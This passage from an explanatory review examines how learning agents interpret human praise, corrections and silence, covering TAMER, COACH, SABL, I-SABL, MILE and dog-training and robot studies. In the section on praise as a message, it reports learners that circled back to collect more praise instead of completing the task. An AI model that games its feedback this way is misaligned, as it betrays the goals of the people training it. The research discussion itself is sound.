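A robot that discarded every step with an unseen reward also did worse than it could have, because it kept using monitoring whenever it watered, which lowered its score. A third robot did much better and came close to the best possible score. It trained a model on the steps where it could see the reward, used the model's predictions on all other steps, and soon stopped using monitoring. This robot also treated silence as no evidence about the reward, but it still learned from the steps where it saw none.

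Its predictions are only as good as the resemblance between monitored and unmonitored cases. When Mohammedalamen and Bowling made rewards visible only in the left half of the room, the robot watered plants properly in both halves. Then they put cacti in the right half, where watering one lost the robot a point that it never saw. The robot watered the cacti about as often as the plants. The expense assistant would likewise keep making a kind of error that its supervisor never notices, such as entering the wrong client code.

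Caution helps with this. Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models and chose a policy that did well even under the models in a random sample that predicted the lowest rewards. The ordinary robot watered one unfamiliar plant about four times per episode. The cautious robots watered it about a fifth as often, and they watered familiar plants slightly more than the ordinary robot did. Kazemipour, Taylor and Bowling (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, prove that their algorithm finds the policy with the best worst case even if some rewards stay hidden forever. An expense assistant that followed this principle might leave a receipt in the pending folder if nobody had ever commented on that kind of receipt. That avoids a hidden error, but the receipt doesn't get filed.

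### Slow learning and false learning

The disadvantage of ignoring silence grows as the assistant improves. If the supervisor detects a share d of errors at random, the assistant makes a given mistake 1/d times, on average, by the time she first corrects it. With C = 0.7, Advise needs three corrections to put the probability that an action is good below 10%. To receive three, the assistant would have to make the mistake about 3.3 times at week 1's detection rate and 7.5 times at week 10's. The remaining mistakes are also rarer by week 10, so repeating one that often could take months.

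This learner discards some silence that would have helped it. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues asked 26 people to judge recorded games of Pac-Man. These teachers stayed silent on 30% of the actions on average, and reading their silence as "good" improved learning. But the recorded play was better than random, and the researchers also found that labeling every action "good" worked better than labeling every action "bad". The benefit may therefore have come mostly from the quality of the play, not from the teachers' silence. An assistant that is right 95% of the time would gain in the same way from approving any of its work that drew no comment, but it would also approve its three uncorrected errors.

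Defenders reply that slow learning is safer than false learning. If the assistant misses a lesson, it stays as it was, and the supervisor can still teach it next month. If it learns a false lesson, somebody has to notice and undo it, and the assistant may build on it in the meantime. This is a good argument when the assistant's work is already acceptable, its remaining errors are easy to fix later, and the supervisor still catches every serious kind of error now and then. It holds for a few taxi rides filed in the wrong category, but not for paying the wrong supplier every week, because the losses mount while the assistant waits for a comment. And if the supervisor never notices wrong client codes, an assistant that learns only from comments will never learn to correct them.

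A learner that ignores silence can also learn something false, contrary to what the reply assumes. With the restaurant receipts, the assistant learned something false from two accurate corrections because it ignored the 48 receipts that drew no comment. It can remove this bias by multiplying the odds of success among entries with a comment by d/p. In week 10 those odds are 1 to 2, d is 40% and p is 1 in 95, so the corrected odds are 19 to 1, or 95%. But to know d and p, the assistant needs something like a formal model of the trainer's strategy, and it can't build one without paying attention to when she stays silent.

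## The view that feedback is relative to what the learner already does

A learner that ignores silence still has to interpret the comments it gets, which also change over time. In week 1, the expense supervisor might answer a correct client code with "Perfect, thank you!" In week 5 the same code gets an "ok", and by week 10 it gets nothing. If the assistant treats her comments as a measure of what a correct code is worth, it will conclude that the code has lost nearly all its value, just as it would if the company had stopped using client codes.

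But she may have been comparing each entry with what she expected by then. A correct code that was a pleasant surprise in week 1 is ordinary by week 10, though it matters just as much to the company.

### How mild praise made a robot move

TAMER is the older training method that made a wheeled robot abandon a correct action. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) explains that TAMER treats feedback as the value of an action under a fixed, ideal policy. The feedback is supposed to depend only on the action, not on what the learner has been doing lately. The learner estimates this value for each action and always picks the one with the highest estimate.

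MacGlashan and colleagues ran TAMER on a TurtleBot, which chose every 33 milliseconds whether to move forward or backward, turn left or right, or stay put. The trainer sent +1, +4 or −1 with a Nintendo Wii controller, and presses in quick succession added up. The rapid rewards that taught the robot to stay near the ball therefore totaled much more than the single reward it later got for staying when it saw both the ball and the cylinder.

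Some made-up numbers show how that single reward made the robot drive forward. Suppose that, with both objects in view, the robot's estimate is 6 for staying and 4 for moving forward. TAMER treats the +1 as a new sample of what staying is worth. If the estimate for staying moves halfway toward that sample, it falls from 6 to 3.5, which is below 4, so the robot drives forward.

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) explain in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that the original version of TAMER updates its estimates only when the feedback isn't zero. The robot would therefore have kept staying if the trainer had stopped giving feedback instead of giving faint praise. With TAMER, a trainer who gradually reduces praise does worse than one who stops all at once.

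MacGlashan and colleagues built this scenario to expose the fault, but TAMER also unlearned behavior in their ordinary training sessions. When they taught the robot to go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder, training on the cylinder erased part of what it had learned about the ball, and the robot drifted off course. One of the co-authors did all the training, so we can't tell from the study how often unlearning would happen with ordinary users.

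### Better or worse than usual

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback resembles the advantage of an action, which is how much better it is than the learner's usual behavior in that situation:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its current policy. A higher Q is better, unlike a higher cost score in Spencer and colleagues' method. V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the available actions, weighted by how often the learner picks each one.

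Suppose the right category for a receipt is worth 10 and the wrong one is worth 4. If the assistant picks the right category 20% of the time, its results are worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2 on average. A right category is then 4.8 better than average and a wrong one is 1.2 worse.

| Chance of the right category | Usual value, V | Advantage of a right entry | Advantage of a wrong entry |
|---|---|---|---|
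| 0.2 | 5.2 | 4.8 | −1.2 |
| 0.5 | 7.0 | 3.0 | −3.0 |
| 0.9 | 9.4 | 0.6 | −5.4 |

So as the assistant improves, praise gets weaker and criticism of its rare errors gets stronger, even though the two values, 10 and 4, and the goal stay the same. At the 95% accuracy of week 10, a right entry has an advantage of only 0.3, which is hardly worth a message.

The same action can even earn praise at first and criticism later. For example, a third category, a general "meals" heading that is vague but not wrong, might be worth 7. Choosing "meals" is an improvement of 3 when the assistant nearly always picks the category worth 4, but a lapse of 3 once it nearly always picks the right one. MacGlashan and colleagues consider this a good way to teach because the learner always has a direction in which to improve. They also like that praise fades, which saves the trainer work and removes the need to declare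 training over.

The formula has an awkward consequence, though. If the assistant picks the wrong category every time, wrong entries are its usual work, so V is 4 and a wrong entry has an advantage of 0. A supervisor who followed the model exactly would not comment on a mistake the assistant always makes, just as she would not comment on an entry it always gets right.

### Learning from the comparison

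MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH, is short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. In an actor-critic method, one part of the program (the actor) chooses actions, and another (the critic) estimates how much better or worse things went than expected. COACH uses the person's feedback in place of the critic. After each action it changes the policy by

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here θ stands for the adjustable numbers that determine the policy, α sets the step size, and f is the feedback. π(s, a) is the probability that the learner takes action a in situation s, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction to change θ to make that action more likely. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and silence leaves θ unchanged. Dividing by π(s, a) gives rare actions bigger steps, to make up for how seldom the learner tries them.

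Even a small reward for staying therefore makes a COACH robot more likely to stay. In MacGlashan and colleagues' trials, the TurtleBot learned five behaviors with COACH in under two minutes each.

To see what fading does to this update, suppose θ is simply the chance that the assistant picks the right category. A right entry then raises θ in proportion to f(right) divided by that chance. Since right entries also occur with that chance, it cancels, and the same happens for wrong entries. Leaving out α, the average change per entry is

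f(right) − f(wrong)

Praise and corrections together give a push of 4.8 + 1.2 = 6 at 20% accuracy and 0.6 + 5.4 = 6 at 90%. The assistant learns just as fast when praise has almost disappeared, because sharper corrections make up the difference. But corrections supply a fifth of the push at 20% accuracy and nine-tenths at 90%, so an uncaught error slows learning most when errors are rare. In week 10 the supervisor catches 40% of errors, and if she gives no praise, the push is 0.4 × 5.7, or about 2.3. The assistant still improves, but at less than half the full speed.

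The supervisor's idea of "usual" needn't be accurate, because only the difference counts. If she believes the assistant is right half the time when it is right 90% of the time, she will give +3 and −3, and the difference is still 6. MacGlashan and colleagues rely on a general version of this result: feedback can be off by any amount, as long as it is off by the same amount for every action in a given situation.

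By the same arithmetic, silence has no fixed meaning on this view. One supervisor might say "good" (+1) about right entries and nothing about wrong ones, while another says nothing about right entries and "no" (−1) about wrong ones. Silence means the entry is wrong with the first supervisor and right with the second. But both score right entries 1 higher than wrong ones, so COACH moves the assistant toward right entries at the same average rate.

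COACH can also apply one feedback signal to many earlier actions. It keeps a record of recent actions, called an eligibility trace, in which older actions count for less. With the settings used on the TurtleBot, an action lost half its weight in under half a second when the trainer sent +1, but only after almost four minutes when the trainer sent +4. The trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then gave a single +4. Afterward, the robot went to the cylinder on its own. This training failed with TAMER because TAMER can't reward a long run of behavior.

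Feedback doesn't always convey degrees of praise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) describes a version of COACH in which feedback can only be −1, 0 or 1, so it can't show how strongly the supervisor approves or disapproves. She can eventually stop praising, but she can't object more strongly to a rare error than to a common one.

### The virtual dog

To test whether people judge behavior by comparison, MacGlashan and colleagues asked online workers to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. A "good" dog took the shortest permitted route, an "alright" dog avoided the green squares but took a detour, and a "bad" dog walked straight across them. Participants learned in advance which kind of dog they had and saw examples of all three.

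After every step, participants set a slider between −50 (a mild electric shock) and 50 (praise and treats), with "do nothing" at zero. The dog followed a script regardless of their feedback, behaving in its usual way for two rounds and taking the "alright" route in the third. The researchers compared responses to the first step of the third round, a step that was the same for everyone.

| Dog's behavior in the first two rounds | Mean feedback | Median feedback | Advantage model predicts |
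|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | Above zero |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | About zero |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | Below zero |

The same step drew praise if the dog had been performing badly and punishment if it hadn't. This is a serious problem for TAMER's assumption and also a problem for Advise, which Griffith and colleagues built on the idea that a label depends only on whether the action is right.

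The results don't fit the advantage model well either. For a dog that had been alright all along, the model predicts feedback near zero because the alright route was its usual behavior, but the feedback was clearly negative. The model also predicts harsher feedback after good behavior than after alright behavior. The means showed the opposite, although the difference between those two groups wasn't statistically significant. Only the bad-dog group differed reliably from the others.

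Participants may have compared the detour with the shortest route, which they were supposed to teach, as well as with the dog's past behavior. Or they may have been annoyed that the dog had ignored two rounds of their feedback. Either way, they kept objecting to mediocre behavior after it had become routine, which should reassure anyone worried that supervisors stop correcting habitual mistakes. But unlike a busy expense supervisor, they had to respond to every step.

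### Praise as a message

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, asked what people expect praise to do. A dog owner might use it as an incentive, something the dog will try to collect, or as a message that a step was correct. If she praises every step along the garden path to the house, a dog that takes praise as a message learns the route, while a dog that collects praise can keep going back to walk the path again without ever going inside.

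Thirty-six of the 39 people who trained virtual dogs in such a garden gave feedback that a praise-collecting dog could exploit in this way. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) had already described these loops and reported that some teachers seemed to wean the dog off rewards as it improved.

The later paper examined the weaning more closely. In one of its experiments, 41 people trained a dog that was scripted to improve steadily and then walk the route perfectly for seven consecutive game days. Praise for correct steps fell by about 0.05 a day on a scale from −1 to 1, but it was still 0.43 after the seven perfect days. The advantage model predicts praise of about zero by then, because correct steps had become the dog's usual behavior. The idea that praise simply marks an action as correct doesn't explain the data on its own either, because praise would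 then have stayed constant.

As in the earlier dog study, people had to respond to each step, so withholding praise saved them no time. A supervisor who has to pause to write a message would probably stop giving feedback sooner.

Lingering praise is harmless to a learner that treats each comment as being about one action, but it can mislead one that credits earlier actions with later praise, as COACH does with its long traces. Under the advantage model, the praise and criticism a learner can expect in any situation average out to zero, so it gains nothing by returning to a situation for more praise. If each correct step still earns 0.43, it does gain by returning. Shah and colleagues prove that their variant of COACH, given ordinary rewards, seeks to maximize the total, so such a learner might well end up walking in circles to collect more praise.

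Ho and colleagues observed this kind of behavior in their last set of experiments, in which people trained programs that actually learned. Three versions of the experiment had 180 participants each. Programs that treated feedback as a message learned to go all the way to the goal. Programs that maximized their total reward learned to stay on the path, but often turned back to collect more praise. Their teachers didn't cut the praise in response, and in some conditions gave slightly more. If people don't adapt their feedback to a learner that misinterprets it, the designer has to make the learner interpret it correctly.

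### Whose idea of usual

MacGlashan and colleagues point out that a trainer would have to "peer inside" the learner to know its policy. In practice, people estimate it fairly well from what they see. In Ho and colleagues' experiment with the seven perfect days, people's ratings of the dog's ability had an average correlation of 0.93 with its true ability while it was improving. Their ratings of how much it had improved since the day before were much less accurate, with a correlation of 0.49.

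Teachers can also see progress where there is none. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots, including some in which the robot wasn't learning. Scripted movements and glances were enough to make it look responsive, and teachers exaggerated their actions and adjusted their timing to suit it. Teachers can also miss real progress, because a robot may be learning all the time without its teacher noticing until the change is large. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) adds that an update after feedback may improve an agent's behavior, leave it unchanged or introduce new failures, and the user has to work out which.

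COACH tolerates a supervisor's mistaken baseline, but the same mistake can mislead an assistant that takes fading praise as proof of its own progress. If the assistant starts writing tidier notes beside its entries, the supervisor may think it has improved and stop praising it, even though it still picks the wrong category as often as before.

Fading praise shows that she expects the assistant to be right more often. In the example with values of 10 and 4, praise for a right entry equals 6 × (1 − p), where p is how often she thinks the assistant gets it right. Praise of 4.8 implies that she expects success 20% of the time, and praise of 0.6 implies 90%. If the assistant knows it is right 90% of the time and still gets 4.8, it can conclude that her estimate is out of date.

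People seem to make similar inferences. Ho and colleagues describe earlier experiments by the psychologist Wulf-Uwe Meyer and others, in which learners took praise well and criticism badly if they thought the teacher didn't know their ability. If they thought the teacher did know it, they took criticism as a compliment and praise badly. In *You did incredibly well!*, 63 children aged 10 to 13 read about pairs of students who got the same score but different praise from their teacher. Inflated praise could make a student seem less smart but more hardworking.

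### Later tests

Shah and colleagues tested how well COACH works when trainers give something other than advantage feedback, either the immediate reward for each action or a 1 for right and a 0 for wrong. The original COACH can settle on a poor policy with either, because it weights distant rewards as heavily as near ones even when the task discounts them. Their corrected version, E-COACH, reached good policies with all three kinds of feedback in a small simulated grid, whereas TAMER had difficulty with advantage feedback. The trainers were simulated, so the results don't show which kind of feedback people give.

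Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, used feedback from fifty human evaluators, who had rated agents for 5 or 10 minutes per game as the agents learned three video games. Ji and Chen suspected that evaluators first reward an agent for exploring and later penalize the same behavior because they now expect it to head for the goal. When they plotted the ratings, similar stretches of play had very different scores, though this was less clear in a bowling game than in the other two. They take this as support for their hypothesis, but the plots don't show when each rating was given, so tired or inattentive evaluators could have produced the same pattern.

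Their remedy is useful even if the explanation is wrong. They compare ratings only within a 5-second window, which holds ten ratings and so gives 45 pairs, and they treat small differences as ties. A standard that drifts over ten minutes barely changes in five seconds, so it drops out of each comparison, much as the baseline drops out of COACH. When the evaluators' feedback was good, a reward model trained on these pairs produced better agents than one trained on the raw scores.

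The expense assistant could use this idea by comparing entries only within the same week. In week 10, it would compare the 2 corrected entries with the 98 that received no comment. It would correctly rank the corrected entries below the rest as a group, but the rest would still include the three errors that nobody caught.

Evidence about people's baselines remains thin. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of changing rewards in machine learning, still cites MacGlashan and colleagues' 2017 paper for the claim that trainers judge improvement relative to current competence. The 2017 paper makes a good case that the learner's record affects feedback, but its case that feedback equals the advantage is much weaker. It is safer for a learner to rely only on the first claim and to conclude that fainter praise for a correct action is no reason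 to abandon it. Praise can also fade because the goal has changed or because the supervisor is tired of typing feedback.

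## The view that silence must be read through the supervisor's habits

Silence from a trainer who only praises means the opposite of silence from one who only scolds. The expense assistant therefore needs information about how often this supervisor comments on right entries and how often on wrong ones before it can interpret the 98 entries that drew no comment in week 10.

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, describe a trainer's habits with three numbers. She misjudges an action with probability ε. If she thinks the action was right, she stays silent with probability μ+, and if she thinks it was wrong, she stays silent with probability μ−. The probability of silence is therefore

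- after a correct action: (1 − ε) × μ+ + ε × μ−
- after a wrong action: ε × μ+ + (1 − ε) × μ−

If μ+ and μ− are equal, silence is equally likely after a correct action and after an error, so it carries no information. If μ+ is lower, silence suggests an error, and if μ− is lower, it suggests a correct action.

The evidence from her comments doesn't depend on her habits in this way. She praises a correct action with probability (1 − ε)(1 − μ+) and a wrong one with probability ε(1 − μ+), so μ+ cancels in the ratio. With ε = 0.05, praise is 19 to 1 evidence that an action was right, and punishment is 19 to 1 evidence that it was wrong, however often she gives either.

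The detection rate in this model is (1 − ε)(1 − μ−). The model has no separate parameter for how often the supervisor fails to look. If she skips entries, μ+ and μ− both rise and move closer together, which makes her silence less informative.

### Four kinds of trainer

Loftin and colleagues had people train a cartoon dog to chase rats that appeared at the edges of the screen, one every two seconds. They sorted the sessions by whether the trainer responded to more than half of the correct actions, and whether the trainer responded to more than half of the wrong ones. Some trainers were volunteers, including students and members of dog-training forums. Others were paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and some of these workers trained a robot, a snake or an arrow instead of a dog.

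| Strategy | Correct actions | Wrong actions | Volunteer sessions | Mechanical Turk sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Usually praises | Usually punishes | 93 | 446 |
| Reward-focused | Usually praises | Usually silent | 125 | 59 |
| Punishment-focused | Usually silent | Usually punishes | 6 | 4 |
| Inactive | Usually silent | Usually silent | 3 | 10 |

Reward-focused training made up 55% of the volunteer sessions but only 11% of the Mechanical Turk sessions. In the first of the two volunteer studies, people with more experience training dogs were more likely to use it. A learner that assumed everyone used the same strategy would therefore misread many trainers, and which ones it misread would depend on where they were recruited.

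The expense supervisor moves from one of the two rare groups to the other. In week 1 she corrects most errors but praises few right entries, which makes her punishment-focused. By week 10 she responds to fewer than half of either, which makes her inactive. Both groups are probably more common outside the dog game, where praise and punishment each took one key press. A supervisor whose only control is an emergency stop can't praise anything, so she is either punishment-focused or inactive.

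### Learning from what the trainer leaves out

Loftin and colleagues' first algorithm, SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning), needs ε, μ+ and μ− in advance. In each situation, it starts by giving every action the same probability of being the right one. After each response or silence, it multiplies each action's probability by how likely that response or silence would be if the action were right, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

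Suppose the dog can run in four directions and its trainer is reward-focused, with ε = 0.05, μ+ = 0.1 and μ− = 0.9. The dog runs left and hears nothing. Silence has probability 0.14 if left was correct and 0.86 if it was wrong, so the probability that left is correct drops from 25% to about 5%. A punishment would have lowered it to just under 2%.

Their second algorithm, I-SABL, works out the trainer's habits as it goes. Where her comments have already shown which action is right, the learner can see how often she stays silent about right and wrong actions. It alternates between estimating her habits from its current guess at the right actions and revising that guess. In each situation it picks the action with the highest score:

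α × (times praised − times punished) + β × (times met with silence)

The weight β is negative if the trainer seems reward-focused, positive if she seems punishment-focused, and close to zero if she seems balanced. Once the learner has worked out the habits of the trainer above, it treats one silence as about 0.6 of a punishment.

In one set of tests, a simulated trainer taught a learner one of 192 possible behaviors, such as reaching a certain square while avoiding certain obstacles. The table shows how many actions and comments the learner needed, on average, to identify the behavior.

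| Simulated trainer | Learner | Actions | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | Infers habits (I-SABL) | 69 | 54 |
| Reward-focused | Knows habits (SABL) | 65 | 51 |
| Reward-focused | Ignores silence | 153 | 71 |
| Reward-focused | Assumes punishment-focused | Mostly failed | – |
| Punishment-focused | Infers habits (I-SABL) | 76 | 15 |
| Punishment-focused | Knows habits (SABL) | 51 | 11 |
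| Punishment-focused | Ignores silence | 191 | 37 |
| Punishment-focused | Assumes reward-focused | Mostly failed | – |

With a simulated trainer that focused on punishment, I-SABL needed 15 comments, while a learner that ignored silence needed 37. As I-SABL improved, the trainer commented less often, and I-SABL correctly treated the silence as confirmation. This worked because the trainer's habits never changed.

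Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues also report results with real people in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*. In their first study, SABL learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two algorithms that treated praise and punishment as scores. But SABL was set to assume a balanced trainer, so it ignored silence, and its lead came from interpreting praise and punishment better. The second study compared I-SABL, which reads silence, with the SABL version that ignored it. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, and SABL did so in 23%. About three-quarters of the sessions in that study began with a reward-focused trainer, which gave I-SABL plenty of informative silence. It would have had much less to gain with the Mechanical Turk workers, who were mostly balanced trainers.

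### When the trainer fades

One volunteer rewarded every correct response at first. As the dog improved, the volunteer "implemented random reward for correct responses" and kept ignoring the wrong ones. This common training method changes what silence means. The next table shows the change for a reward-focused trainer who gradually stops praising and a punishment-focused trainer who gradually stops punishing, both with ε = 0.05.

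| Trainer | μ+ | μ− | Silence if correct | Silence if wrong | What one silence is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 6 to 1 for an error |
| Praises half as often or so | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.88 | 1.7 to 1 for an error |
| Rarely praises | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Nothing |
| Punishment-focused | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 6 to 1 for a correct action |
| Punishes half as often or so | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 1.7 to 1 for a correct action |
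| Rarely punishes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Nothing |

A SABL learner that keeps its original settings after a reward-focused trainer has phased out praise will count each silence as about 6 to 1 evidence of an error, and three in a row as 232 to 1, although the silences no longer mean anything. If it had been praised three times for an action, five silences would outweigh that praise. It would then try something else, hear nothing again, and lose confidence in that too. An assistant could abandon the correct date format in this way, just because its supervisor had stopped praising that choice.

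With a punishment-focused trainer who has faded, the same learner counts three silences as 232 to 1 evidence that an action was right. A correction counts 19 to 1 against the action, so it would take two to reverse that conclusion. The expense assistant would be further off if it still used week 1's ratio of 10 to 1 in week 10. It would treat three uncorrected conference fees as 1,000 to 1 evidence that it has the right category, when the true figure is less than 5 to 1.

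Wrongly reading silence as approval is also harder to discover, because the learner keeps an old mistake and does nothing new to attract attention. A learner that instead abandons a correct action starts making visible mistakes, and Loftin and colleagues cite earlier research in which a learner's mistakes prompted people to give more feedback.

I-SABL doesn't fix this, because it assumes that the trainer's habits never change. Suppose the learner has taken 200 actions that are known to be right, and the trainer was silent after 28 of them, or 14%. She then fades, and is silent after 45 of the next 50 right actions. I-SABL pools all 250 and gets a silence rate of 29%, although her current rate is 90%. If she has always been silent after about 87% of wrong actions, I-SABL still treats each silence as 3 to 1 evidence of an error. She would have to watch about 1,300 right actions after fading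 before the pooled rate reached 80%.

And this is a favorable case, because the learner knows which actions were right. If it doesn't know, silence after 90% of its actions looks much like the silence after 86% that the old trainer would have given a learner that got everything wrong.

Complete fading was rare in the dog game. Of the 126 volunteer sessions that began reward-focused, only 2 ended inactive. But the sessions were short, and the trainers had nothing else to do.

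### Keeping up with a changing trainer

The simplest fix is to give old data less weight. If each action counts 2% less than the one after it, the learner in the last example would estimate the silence rate at about 62% after the 50 faded actions, instead of 29%. But this leaves it with the equivalent of only about 50 recent actions to learn from. For the expense assistant in week 10, 50 entries contain two or three errors and one correction, which is hardly enough to estimate a detection rate.

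A learner could also treat the trainer's strategy as hidden and able to switch at any time. Suppose it starts with a 99% chance that its trainer is still reward-focused and a 1% chance that she has faded her praise. If she says nothing after three actions that it is sure were right, the chance that she has faded her praise rises to 73%. It can then stop treating silence as evidence against its less certain actions. But this works only if the learner is sure about some actions and stays sure of them while the praise disappears.

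The remaining possibility is to let μ+ and μ− depend on the learner's competence, which would build in the policy-dependent feedback that MacGlashan and colleagues describe. The learner would then expect less praise as it improves. But it would also use its estimate of its own competence to interpret silence, then use the silence to revise that estimate. A learner that overrated itself could take every silence as confirmation that its estimate was right.

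Loftin and colleagues say that their model could be extended to trainers who change, but they didn't test this. The closest thing to a test is Ji and Chen's method of comparing ratings within a 5-second window, but their evaluators gave ratings throughout, so it provides little evidence about silence.

### Why people step in

Loftin and colleagues' model has a rate of silence but no reason for it. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model the decision itself, for a person who watches a robot and can take over. They assume that she has to decide before she sees what the robot will do, so she relies on what she expects from it. The probability that she takes over is

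Φ(value of her own action − value she expects from the robot's action − c)

Here c is the effort of taking over, and Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The probability is 50% when her action is better by exactly c. If her own action is worth 10, she expects the robot's to be worth 6, and c is 3, she takes over 84% of the time. If she comes to trust the robot and expects 9, the figure drops to 2%. If she still expects 6 but is tired and c has risen to 5, it drops to 16%. A learner can't tell trust from fatigue from the takeovers alone.

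On this account, a supervisor's silence partly reflects the robot's reputation. If the robot makes a mistake after a long run of good work, the supervisor may say nothing because she didn't expect one.

MILE trains two neural networks together. One learns the task and the other learns what the person expects the robot to do, and both learn from when the person took over and when she didn't. In four simulated tasks, MILE matched or beat the best of the other methods. However, the simulated people followed MILE's own model of when to intervene, which gave it an advantage. A test with a real person and a robot arm is more convincing. The arm had to fit an eight-sided block through a matching hole, and with MILE it succeeded 80% of the time after four rounds of three attempts each. The other methods hardly improved.

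Korkmaz and Bıyık also had 10 people supervise the arm, and the model predicted when they would take over better than an ordinary neural network or a baseline that always predicted "no takeover". But Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that people have an accurate idea of what the robot will do, and they train on all the data collected so far with one model of the person's expectations. A supervisor who came to trust the robot halfway through would be a problem for MILE, much as the fading trainer is for I-SABL.

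MILE also uses only the current situation, whereas people often wait to see whether a robot recovers. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) allows for this in a model of emergency stops. Each action adds to a running total according to how much worse it was than the best one, older actions count for less, and a higher total makes a stop more likely. A long run without a stop is then stronger evidence that the robot is acting well than a short one. Suppose every action is 1 point worse than the best, each point adds about 10% to the chance of a stop, and an action loses half its weight at each step. The supervisor would let three such actions in a row pass 65% of the time, but ten in a row only about 17%.

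People's actual interventions are closer to this second picture. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm for about 200,000 steps in all. They tended to take over when the robot had stopped making progress, and its actions just before a takeover were hardly worse than its other actions. The participants were watching for a lack of progress as well as for failure, which may explain part of this. Supervisors would therefore often stay silent after a single bad move in a good run, contrary to what most of Luo and colleagues' simulations of RLIF assume.

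Teegavarapu and colleagues then tried to predict takeovers in data they had set aside.

| Model of the supervisor | Predicted takeovers that happened | Actual takeovers it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Takes over at random, at the usual rate | 8% | 8% |
| Takes over after a bad action | 11% | 45% |
| Takes over when progress stalls | 18% | 61% |

The model based on progress was the best of the three, but more than four in five of the takeovers it predicted didn't happen. Predicting the exact step at which someone will act is hard, so the model may still be useful, but it is a weak basis for firm conclusions from any one silence.

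### When the model of the supervisor is wrong

The main objection to this approach is that a wrong model of the supervisor can do more harm than having none. In Loftin and colleagues' simulations, a learner that ignored silence learned the task slowly, while one that assumed the opposite of the supervisor's strategy usually never learned it.

Research on inferring people's goals from their behavior supports this view. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares a robot that knows a person's biases with one that assumes the person usually picks the better option, and finds that the mistaken assumption did far more damage than the biases themselves. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), the robot is wrong about which responses were open to the person. In the worst case, her response is the one that serves her true goal least among those the robot thinks she had, so the robot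 concludes that she wants the opposite. An assistant that doesn't know its supervisor is on vacation makes a milder version of this mistake, because it thinks she could have objected.

Statistical corrections are vulnerable too. Wang and colleagues prove that their method of learning from users who copy answers is unbiased, but only if it has the right probabilities for who liked an answer and who tends to copy. Suppose users like 80% of a certain kind of answer. If they copy half of the ones they like, there is a 67% chance that a user liked an answer she didn't copy, but if they copy 90%, the chance falls to 29%. Wang and colleagues tested the method with simulated copying habits, so it hasn't been tested on users whose habits drift.

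How accurate does a model have to be? Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, have a discouraging answer and an encouraging one. They prove that a person can behave almost exactly as the learner's model predicts and still lead it to a badly wrong idea of her goal. But in their proof, she departs from the model at precisely the actions that end up in the data, which is unlikely to happen by chance. If people's choices respond to their goals in a reasonably regular way, the expected squared error in the inferred goal is at most

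(2 / c) × D

where D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's behavior and the model, and c (not the effort cost in MILE) measures how sharply the choices depend on the goal. Halving the model's error then halves the limit on the damage. Their experiments, some of them with data from real people, also found that small errors in the model did little harm.

This theorem concerns demonstrations, not silence, but the same measure shows how quickly a fixed model becomes inaccurate as a trainer responds less often. If the learner still assumes μ+ = 0.1 when the true value has risen to 0.2, the divergence for her responses to correct actions is 0.03. It is 0.40 when μ+ reaches 0.5, and 1.47 at 0.9. A guarantee for small errors is therefore reassuring when μ+ is 0.2, but not when it is 0.9.

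Defenders can also reply that every learner assumes something about its supervisor. A learner that ignores silence behaves as if μ+ and μ− were equal, and one that takes silence as approval behaves as if μ− were lower. Nobody has checked these assumptions either. Sometimes a crude assumption is good enough. Cederborg and colleagues told some of their Pac-Man teachers that the learner would take silence to mean it could have done better. Reading those teachers' silence as "good" still worked better than reading it as "bad", probably because most of the play was good. The researchers suggest that future learners should fit the interpretation of silence to each teacher.

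Another reply is to rely less on the model. Teegavarapu and colleagues use theirs to simulate people when testing algorithms, and the algorithms' rankings changed with the choice of model. Their own learning algorithm gives a bonus to the actions people take when they intervene and otherwise learns from whether the task succeeds, without interpreting silence. The expense assistant has no such success signal. Pronovost and colleagues likewise want methods that work whether or not a supervisor's interventions are informative.

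A learner that does use a model can limit the damage by doubting it. Suppose the reward-focused trainer's learner thinks there is a 30% chance that she has faded and no longer praises much. One silence is then 2.4 to 1 evidence of an error instead of 6 to 1. Three silences are only 3 to 1 evidence instead of 232 to 1, because a long silence also makes it more likely that she has faded. The evidence never gets much stronger than that, however long the silence lasts. But if she hasn't faded, the learner can no longer conclude from her silence that it is wrong, so she has to tell it.

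## The view that supervisor and learner should settle what silence means

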